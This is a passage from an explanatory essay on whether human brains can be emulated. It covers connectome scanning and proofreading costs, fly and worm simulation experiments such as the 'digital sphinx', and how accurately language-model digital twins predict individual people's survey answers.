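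Correcting the tracing of neurons has so far taken more human labour than any other step. The largest mapped piece of human cortex, about a cubic millimetre, contains some 16,000 cells. Experts needed over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

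PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, has greatly reduced this labour. It generates many ways of joining the fragments that the tracing software produces, and a second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people have checked, scores each result on whether it has the shape of a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it raised proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. Schons gives its rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. With PATHFINDER, proofreading a human brain would take 4 billion hours if estimated by number of neurons, or 18 billion if estimated by volume. That is a year's work for two million to nine million people. However, proofreading speed depends on software, and a further thousandfold improvement would make the work affordable.

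A different approach gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, like a barcode, so that software can match two pieces of the same cell across a gap. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But the method uses viruses to carry genes into living neurons, so a person who wanted an accurate scan would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

Schons expects software to take over almost all proofreading in the next few years. Assuming this and today's prices for microscopes and storage, Schons estimates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The raw images would take up more than 2 zettabytes, over a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025, though compression can already shrink such images 128-fold.

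### Scanning a living brain

If a scanner could read synapses through the skull, nobody would have to die for their brain to be measured, but every known way of measuring a living brain faces a physical obstacle. The sharpest MRI scanners resolve a little under half a millimetre, about a thousand times the width of a synapse. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes have to sit beside the neurons they record, and enough of them to cover the brain would wreck it. X-rays pass through the whole head and have resolved details under 40 nanometres in specially prepared samples, but the dose required would damage living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

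The conclusion should hold permanently for any scanner outside the head, even if the engineer is an AI far more capable than any human, because such an AI could not stop light from scattering or make a large dose of X-rays harmless. It could still make proofreading almost free, design faster microscopes and infer some of the missing chemistry from the shapes of cells.

The case against machines inside the head is weaker. In discussing mice, Zanichelli and colleagues allow a speculative exception for neural dust, a proposed swarm of tiny implanted sensors. The amount of data doesn't rule out a swarm that inspects synapses, since sending out the 2.7 petabytes needed to describe a brain's synapses would take a year at 86 megabytes a second. But the brain would change during that year, and nobody has a design for sensors that could read a synapse without disturbing it.

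A capable AI would also need time for a destructive scan. One expansion procedure takes four to five days per batch, regardless of the chemist's skill, and the scan would require building thousands of microscopes. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up the software, because chemistry and physics limit how fast many steps can go.

Because the scan destroys the brain and kills the person, an AI could not use the copy to predict what she will do next, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a copy. The copy could still reveal what she knew, or carry on in her place. To predict people who are still alive, the AI would have to rely on something less than an emulation, such as a behavioural imitation.

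### How a brain changes

The rules are well understood for processes that take milliseconds and poorly understood for those that take days.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons combine their inputs and fire | Equations have matched recordings since 1952 |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Recently used synapses weaken or strengthen, then recover | Simple models work well |
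| Minutes to hours | Synapses become lastingly stronger or weaker | Models fit laboratory stimulation, but may not fit ordinary life |
| Days to weeks | Synapses and branches grow or disappear | Nobody can follow these changes reliably |

Even at the scale of milliseconds, the equations for neurons contain constants that vary from cell to cell and have to be measured, such as the number of ion channels of each kind. Recording a brain's ordinary activity doesn't determine these constants, because many different sets of them produce the same activity. Neuroscientists can narrow the possibilities by making one neuron fire and recording how others respond. In mice, they do this with light, after altering the animals' genes so that chosen neurons react to it. They cannot do the same in a living person's brain.

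To copy a human brain, then, researchers would have to infer much of what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, expects that scientists would need to do this even with vastly more computing power. The plan is to learn how structure predicts function in fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

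Slower changes are harder to study because examining a synapse with the best microscopes destroys it, so researchers can't examine it again later in the day to see how it has changed. Neurons in a dish survive repeated measurement, but the signals they receive are artificial. Lasting changes also depend on which genes are active and on sleep, stress and hormones. Hundreds of signalling molecules called neuropeptides may influence them too, but researchers have working sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuropeptides and other modulators.

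An emulation that left out lasting changes to the synapses could not form new memories. If a friend told the copy of the retired teacher that the bus tax had passed, the news would set off activity in her neurons and change how some of her synapses respond for a few seconds. Every connection would then return to the strength it had on the day of the scan, and the next morning she would still be wondering how the vote will go.

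A copy that follows slightly wrong rules might be a recognisable but altered version of the person. Drugs can have this effect while leaving a person's wiring largely intact. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories, and some antidepressants change emotional reactions. Someone taking them is still recognisable to her family, but she may not be quite herself. Errors in the rules might change the copy in a similar way, but permanently.

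Errors could also build up. If the model strengthened a synapse by 1 per cent too much each day and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such changes, but the model would have to reproduce those accurately too. Talking to the copy for an hour would therefore be a poor test of whether it would still resemble the original a year later.

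### How long a good copy stays in step

Even with a perfect scan and perfect rules, the activity in the copy's brain would start to differ from the original's within a fraction of a second. In *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues found that one extra spike in a single neuron in a rat's cortex led to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Each of those can disturb other neurons in turn. Inhibition keeps the total amount of firing from growing out of control, but soon different neurons are firing at different moments. A rounding error in the copy or a stray molecule in the original could start the same process.

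This does limited damage, because brains work reliably despite constant disturbances of this kind. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must rely either on how often neurons fire or on large, fast inputs that stand out from the noise. A copy that reproduced both could still work even if it got individual spikes wrong.

The fair standard is therefore the noise floor, though it is hard to measure in a person, who remembers the first trial and can't be reset to the same starting point as a computer can. Researchers could work around this by giving the teacher a long questionnaire in March and again in April, scanning her in May and giving the copy the same questionnaire in June. If June's answers differ from April's by no more than April's differed from March's, researchers can't use the questionnaire to distinguish the copy's errors from her ordinary variation. But a questionnaire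 covers only a small part of a person, and after May the original would no longer be available for checking the rest.

Two people can say different things and still have the same character, so a copy should match a person's tendencies for much longer than it matches her exact words. However, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) contrasts the brain with the weather. A butterfly may change whether a storm arrives on a particular day but almost certainly won't change how often storms occur, whereas one neuron's firing could plausibly contribute to a very bad decision that affects the rest of a person's life.

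A teacher and her copy might hold the same opinions and tell the same jokes for years before one accepts an invitation that the other declines. Different surroundings would probably make them diverge sooner, particularly if the copy lived in a simulated room. Nobody has copied a person, so any figure for how long they would take to diverge is a guess.

### Could quantum physics forbid an exact copy?

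Aaronson mainly asks whether anything prevents exact prediction in principle. He recalls a commenter who objected that there is no need to bring in quantum mechanics, because brains are already hard to predict for many more ordinary reasons. Aaronson answers that people can always imagine a future technology that overcomes a practical obstacle, so only a law of physics would settle the question.

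The law he has in mind is the no-cloning theorem. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β fix the odds of reading 0 or 1. A machine that copied any qubit onto a blank one would have to turn (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ into

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

If a machine copied a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the joint state of the two qubits would contain squares and products of α and β. Quantum states evolve linearly, which cannot produce such terms, so no machine can copy every possible qubit state. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the measurement yields only a 0 or a 1 and loses α and β. If some detail of a brain exists only as an unknown quantum state, no scanner can duplicate it.

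That alone would not make people unpredictable in Aaronson's sense, which requires Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics for cases in which even the odds are unknown. Radioactive decay doesn't qualify, because physicists know the odds precisely even though nobody can say when a particular atom will decay. Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have survived from the early universe without leaving any record from which an observer could learn their state. If a photon carrying a freebit struck someone's brain, it might shift a few molecules near a sodium channel, open the channel, make a neuron fire and so influence a decision. A predictor could not give the odds of that decision without measuring the freebit, and the measurement might change its state.

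Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and presents it as a possibility to explore. It requires the photon to influence the decision within seconds and leave no other traces that a predictor could measure instead, and it requires freebits to exist. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, might carry some freebits. But it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and Aaronson points out that someone in a deep mine would be shielded from it.

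Aaronson's argument doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer. Critics of quantum theories of the mind often object that the brain is too warm and noisy, since collisions with water molecules and ions destroy delicate quantum states almost at once. That is strong evidence against the brain being a quantum computer, but the freebit only has to disturb a molecule before its quantum state is lost, and the rat experiment suggests that brains are good at amplifying small disturbances.

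Noise causes more trouble for the argument in another way. Countless random events jostle a neuron that is close to firing, and one more photon may hardly change its chance of firing. Aaronson accepts similar reasoning for the weather, where adding a butterfly would barely alter a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm. He thinks brains may be different because a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold, so a tiny change could have a drastic effect. But noise blurs the threshold, so a slightly larger input makes firing only slightly more likely.

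The objection Aaronson takes most seriously concerns a program that converses as well as a person and settles close decisions by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If freebits affect the gerbil, nobody can fully predict the program, yet it seems absurd that the gerbil should give the program a freedom it would otherwise lack. Aaronson replies that one could disconnect the gerbil without changing the program, whereas a brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking.

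He also concedes that the smallest details relevant to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem matters. A scan could then record everything relevant, and the copy would replace only the noise. This seems more likely, because a synapse is hundreds of nanometres wide and its strength depends on many molecules, which a scan could count without copying their quantum states. But nobody has shown that such a count would be enough.

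### The rungs that remain

A simulation can't predict a person's exact words beyond the first moments, except where the situation leaves her little choice. The copied teacher will say hello when the canvasser does, but ordinary noise is enough to change her next sentence. If freebits exist, the simulation couldn't even give accurate odds for some of her decisions.

Her tendencies are a more realistic target, because no known law of physics prevents a destructive scan from capturing them. The scan would have to record the right molecules, and a simulation that runs for much longer than a conversation would also need nearly correct rules for how experience changes the brain lastingly. Schons guesses that a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. A wiring map alone is estimated to cost more than that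 at today's prices, so Schons presumably expects scanning to become cheaper. The Allen Institute also thinks human emulation is likely a few decades away, but this is hardly independent support, since one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons.

Even that forecast is not for a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would simulate a typical person. Emulation is a much worse way to find group averages. A poll of 1,000 voters would require scanning 1,000 brains, because a single generic brain would supply only one set of opinions. At $10 billion a scan, the poll would cost $10 trillion, and the scans would kill all the voters.

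## What have simulated worm, fly and fish brains shown so far?

Biologists have had a wiring map, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and now have several of the fruit fly. These animals are therefore the best available test of whether a connectome and simple rules for neurons are enough to simulate an animal.

### The worm

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its connectome leaves out much of what they do. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength. The neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) point out that this may be one reason the wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity travels through a living worm.

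BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is among the more detailed attempts to simulate a worm. It connects models of the worm's neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. But the team also fitted the model to recordings of neural activity, so the zigzag doesn't show that the wiring alone would produce it. Zigzagging is also only one behaviour. Real worms lay eggs and learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill, and a faithful emulation would have to do these things without being fitted to each one. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that worm models have reproduced specific behaviours, not the whole animal.

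### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues built a much larger model and did much less fitting. It simulates about 127,000 neurons from an adult fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with identical settings. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. A spike's effect on the next neuron is proportional to the number of synapses connecting them. The spike raises or lowers that neuron's voltage depending on the signalling chemical the first neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images.

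The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. Because the effect leaks away as it builds up, under the model's equations one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. About 160 synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Every neuron in the model is silent until someone stimulates part of the network. In one experiment, the team stimulated the neurons that taste sugar. In every run, activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, activity reached MN9 in one run out of 100.

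The model was correct on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could check against real flies. These are mostly yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it stops the fly from feeding. The largest group comes from a screen of 106 cell types, in which the researchers used light to activate one type at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that activating any of 11 types would make the fly extend it, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did, contrary to the model's predictions.

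That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. This is probably the source of the claim, reported by Futurism, that the model predicted a simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. But only 14 of the 106 types extended the proboscis at all, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Without the screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84 per cent. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the score measures how well the model identifies the neurons in a few circuits, not how closely it matches a fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues don't expect even the model's firing rates to be accurate.

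Some of the errors have a clear cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another neuron that normally suppresses the response. In the model, that neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

### Giving the brain a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lets readers tell what came from the connectome and what did not.

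| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections within the brain | The fly connectome |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Vision | Another published model, which had little effect on what the fly did |
| Links between brain and body | A small set of neurons, which the team matched by hand to commands such as turning or grooming |
| Leg movements | Existing controllers for a published virtual body, trained to imitate real flies |
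| Nerve cord | Missing |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes events in the virtual world to the brain model, reads the activity of the chosen neurons and sends the matching commands to the body. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. Eon's virtual body could already walk, so the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

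Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly. The brain model may well be doing something fly-like, but the video can't show that.

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published the male fly's connectome, which made the missing nerve cord easier to supply. The connectome covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can trace a path from the senses to the motor neurons within one animal (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), one developer fed frames of *Doom* to the simulated sensory neurons and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the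 player took damage. Another had the network play *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumped about and kept bumping into walls. IlSoftware.it notes that people had decided which cells would trigger which game commands in the *Doom* project.

Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly. He argued that a connectome only partly constrains a simulation, because it omits the exact strengths and delays of synapses and the electrical properties of neurons. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find also lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its creator said it had been overtrained on a single track and could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the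 task without the fly's wiring.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *The digital sphinx* by deliberately using the wrong brain. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, and attached them to a virtual fly. The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles and movements of its joints. The team fed the sensors' signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell.

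At the other end, they added an artificial neural network that converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies. The worm's own connections stayed fixed throughout.

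The hybrid walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs, even though a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons controlling its legs. The realism came from the trained network, which needed only a sufficiently varied input signal.

Convincing behaviour is evidence of faithful internal workings only if a model without them would be less likely to produce it. Suppose a faithful fly model would walk realistically 95 per cent of the time, and an unfaithful one trained to imitate flies would do so 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the model walk realistically should then put the chance that it is faithful at about 51 per cent.

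eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three reviews. The reviewers accepted the paper's warning but had reservations about how far it went. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they did not try one, or shuffle the worm's connections to see whether the walking got worse. Walking may also be an unusually easy case, and probably easier than navigating by sight, because walking and a worm's crawling are both rhythmic. The trained network might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits, which would make the model less meaningless than it looks.

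These objections leave it uncertain why the sphinx works, but they do little to weaken the main point, because the fly walked even though its brain was certainly the wrong one. One reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered the model's flaw if they had used a fly's connectome and had not known in advance that something was wrong.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the wiring from a real fly's connectome as the structure of a controller and trained it to move a virtual fly. It learned from less experience than the alternatives they tried, which suggests that the wiring is a useful starting point for learning to move like a fly. The study doesn't show that the wiring could produce this movement without training.

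### Shuffling the wires

A better test is to compare the real connectome with a shuffled one, without training either. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), using a female fly's brain and nerve cord and the settings from Shiu's model. Across nine arenas, their virtual flies reached an average of 30.25 of the 32 odour sources. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number and type that each neuron had, the flies reached only 5.8, compared with 2.2 for random wandering.

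In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the model and traced the fly's navigation to a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand, rather than to the fly's wiring. The rule compares the odour on the fly's two sides and steers accordingly. The brain supplies a single number, which sets whether the fly turns towards or away from the smell, and how strongly. With that number fixed at +1, a fly with shuffled wiring reached 22.9 odour sources and one with intact wiring reached 23.5. With the rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9, no better than a random walk.

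With the intact wiring, the rebuild reached only 22.8 sources, fewer than the original, so it may differ in other ways. But Minnick and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. In an arena with three sources, fixing the number near its normal value raised the average for flies with shuffled wiring from 0.10 to 2.55 sources. The team acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

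The successful simulated flies also had unrealistic brain activity. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that encode smells respond to a given odour, whereas in the model 68 per cent responded to either of two quite different odours. Minnick and colleagues could bring this figure into a realistic range by weakening one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, but the simulated flies had found nearly all the food without this correction.

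Some behaviour does come from the wiring. Muñoz Arias put both the female and male fly connectomes into virtual bodies, without training the connections between them. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. Pushing a leg joint activated the motor neurons that resist the push, and this reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. But neither nervous system could hold the body upright or make it walk on six legs. In free flight, the virtual fly tipped over within a quarter of a second unless a separately trained controller took over.

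The feeding response survived when Muñoz Arias exchanged connections among neurons of the same type, but almost disappeared when the synapse counts were shuffled. For this response, at least, a simulation needs the right cell types and roughly the right connection strengths, but not each cell's exact partners.

That is good news for simulating a typical fly, but less helpful for copying a particular one, whose peculiarities may lie in those details. Existing maps may not record them reliably. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares a circuit that tracks a fly's heading across four flies, and across several reconstructions of the same fly. Reconstructions of one fly can differ about as much as those of different flies, depending on how researchers process the data. If a model behaves differently from the fly it copies, a mapping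 error might therefore be the cause.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

Larval zebrafish allow a more direct measure of fidelity, because they are transparent and researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain in a live fish. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google researchers and their collaborators released in 2025, uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responds to different visual scenes. The neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. A model receives a stretch of the recording and forecasts every neuron's brightness over roughly the next 30 seconds.

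The score is the average size of the errors over all neurons and time steps. If a neuron's brightness is 0.30 and the model predicts 0.25, the error is 0.05. In the first published results, the better models beat simple methods such as predicting each neuron's usual brightness, but still had plenty of room to improve. As with simulations of a person, the fair target is the noise floor rather than a perfect score.

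Matching recorded brain activity is harder to fake than walking, because a model has to reproduce the activity of tens of thousands of neurons instead of the movement of six legs. But a model could score well without being an emulation. It can learn that two groups of neurons tend to be active together without copying the connections that cause this, and it may then fail when someone silences one of the groups. The recordings are also too slow to show individual spikes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method can yet capture spikes across a whole brain in any animal.

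The researchers are mapping the wiring of the same fish. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary dataset combining a fish's activity with its wiring is already public. Modellers could use it to test whether knowing the wiring improves the forecasts. A stricter test would be to stimulate or silence chosen neurons in a living fish and see whether the model predicts the effects.

### From flies to people

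The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The fly results give little support to co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross's argument that, once a fly brain controls a virtual body, emulating a mouse is only a matter of scale. The fly models go wrong largely because they lack kinds of information that a larger map of the same sort would also lack. In Minnick's model, for example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because the two communicate mainly through gap junctions, direct electrical connections that the map omits. The team repaired the pathway by adding a connection by hand, which they knew to do only because biologists had already studied that pathway in living flies. Such studies will be much harder to do for most pathways in a human brain.

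Flies may also be unusually easy to simulate. Mineault points out that their brains are very similar between individuals and that wiring drives much of their behaviour, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model that uses average properties for each cell type could therefore reproduce a fly's feeding reflex, but a human model built the same way could lose most of what distinguishes one person from another.

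A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues more hopefully that larger brains may depend less on any single neuron, just as artificial neural networks often keep working after engineers delete connections or store their numbers less precisely. Another commenter replied that small random errors tend to cancel out, unlike an error that affects every synapse in the same way, as a dose of LSD would. The reply seems right about the errors most likely to matter, since a model that leaves out a signalling chemical leaves it out everywhere.

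These results don't show that emulating a human is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the lack of a faithful worm emulation may partly reflect a lack of effort. But the results do suggest that nobody should trust a human emulation until a worm or fly emulation has worked when tested on behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

The sphinx also suggests how a human emulation could appear to succeed before it had. Engineers might use a language model to turn an emulated brain's activity into speech, just as Brunton's team used a trained network to turn a worm's activity into steps. The combined system could converse fluently even if the emulated brain were badly wrong, and if the language model had also read the person's letters, it might fool her friends. To test whether the emulated brain's wiring mattered, the engineers could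 shuffle its connections and see whether her friends noticed any difference.

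## How well do language models imitate particular people?

Researchers can make a digital twin of a real person without a brain scan, by putting what they know about the person into a language model's prompt (the text the model receives before it replies) and instructing the model to answer new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to make more than 2,000 twins. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. To make a twin, a researcher pastes that participant's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt above a new questionnaire.

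This costs almost nothing compared with an emulation. The pasted answers come to about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. At $2 per million tokens, OpenAI's list price for GPT-4.1 in 2025, processing them costs about six cents. An emulated brain would cost around $40,000 an hour to run, after a scan costing billions. The twin is cheap because the language model has already learned from text how people in general talk and what they tend to think, so the record only has to supply what is different about one person. This also makes twins hard to judge, because a model with no record would guess many of her answers correctly. The useful measure is how much more accurate the twin is than that model.

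### Two hours with an interviewer

The best results for particular people come from long interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI voice interviewer that questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and views, and generated follow-up questions from their replies. Participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played several economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of these again, apart from the interview. In the main test, the researchers gave a language model a participant's transcript, had it choose an answer to each survey question, and counted how often it chose the same answer as the participant.

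The team's first twins, built with GPT-4o in 2024, matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the work with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from interviews match participants' answers 69.4 per cent of the time, and also giving the twins participants' answers to other survey questions raises this to 72.8 per cent. Participants gave the same answer again 79.5 per cent of the time.

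A score of 85 per cent is further from a copy than it sounds, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent of the participants' own consistency. Twins built only from demographic facts, such as age, race and party, reach 60.4 per cent. A more informative measure is how much of the 20.2-point gap between the common answer's accuracy and the participants' own consistency a twin closes. The best twins close 13.5 points, or 67 per cent of the gap, which is still impressive for twins built from an interview and a questionnaire.

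Much of the benefit of the interviews seems to come from a few facts. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

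The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Twins with full records did no better than twins with only demographic facts, or than guessing that everyone would choose the average amount. What people say about themselves in interviews may be a poor predictor of what they do when money is at stake.

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) object that outsiders cannot check the interview data, and that models may have learned well-known surveys and their results in training. Three members of Park's team co-founded Simile, the company behind the earnings-call forecasts. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards.

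### Centaur and the next choice

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. The training took about five days on a single chip.

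Each model's score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people actually made, so a lower score is better. On people whose data Centaur had not seen, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a 64 per cent chance, while Llama gave it 56 per cent and the psychologists' models 57 per cent. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also continued to predict choices well when the experimenters changed the story around a task from spaceships seeking treasure to magic carpets.

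Most critics have attacked Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that it relies on resemblance in its outputs and departs from what theories of human learning require. These criticisms do little harm to Centaur as an imitation of behaviour, which doesn't have to copy anyone's internal steps. Criticisms of the behaviour itself are more damaging. *Science* (2025) reported that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) describes its understanding of instructions as a fundamental limitation, which matters if it is to predict how people behave in experiments outside its training data.

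Centaur also has very little information about any individual. It predicts a participant's next choice from her earlier choices in the same experiment, so it can detect that she is cautious with gambles, but not that she taught for thirty years. When Peng's team used it as the base model for digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may have been the older Llama model it is built on or the format of their questions.

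### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test than the General Social Survey. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the *Twin-2K-500* panel. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answered the same questions. Many of the questions had never appeared in print, so the model could not have learned the usual answers to them.

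To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between people's answers and their twins' answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation for each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

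| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from the base model. The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014, and the difference between using the full record and using 14 demographic facts could be due to chance. The record improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but a correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

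High accuracy and low correlation can occur together when most people answer alike. Suppose ten voters rate a bus tax from 1 to 7. Eight of them answer 5, a retired teacher answers 3 and her neighbour answers 7. The table compares two sets of digital twins.

| | Eight typical voters | The teacher | Her neighbour | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5 | 3 | 7 | | |
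| Twins that all answer 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Twins that are always one point too low | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 |

The twins that all answer 5 make a total error of 4 points across ten people, an average of 0.4 on a scale that spans 6 points, so their accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6 = 0.93. But their answers don't distinguish the teacher from her neighbour. The correlation is undefined when every twin gives the same answer, and Peng's team counted it as zero. The other twins are less accurate but rank everyone correctly, so they would be far more useful to a canvasser deciding whose door to knock on. In a milder case from the studies, the full record raised the correlation on a question about feeling a lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

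### Five distortions

Peng's paper identifies five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's. The twins resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of their own person (0.252 away). Some of the 0.252 distance comes from people's own inconsistency. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, cites a repeat accuracy of 0.817 for the same panel on other tasks, which means that people's own answers moved by 0.183 when they answered again.

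The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were even closer, at 0.132, to the answers of twins given only the 14 demographic facts, so the teacher's twin would answer much as any woman of her age, income and party might. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

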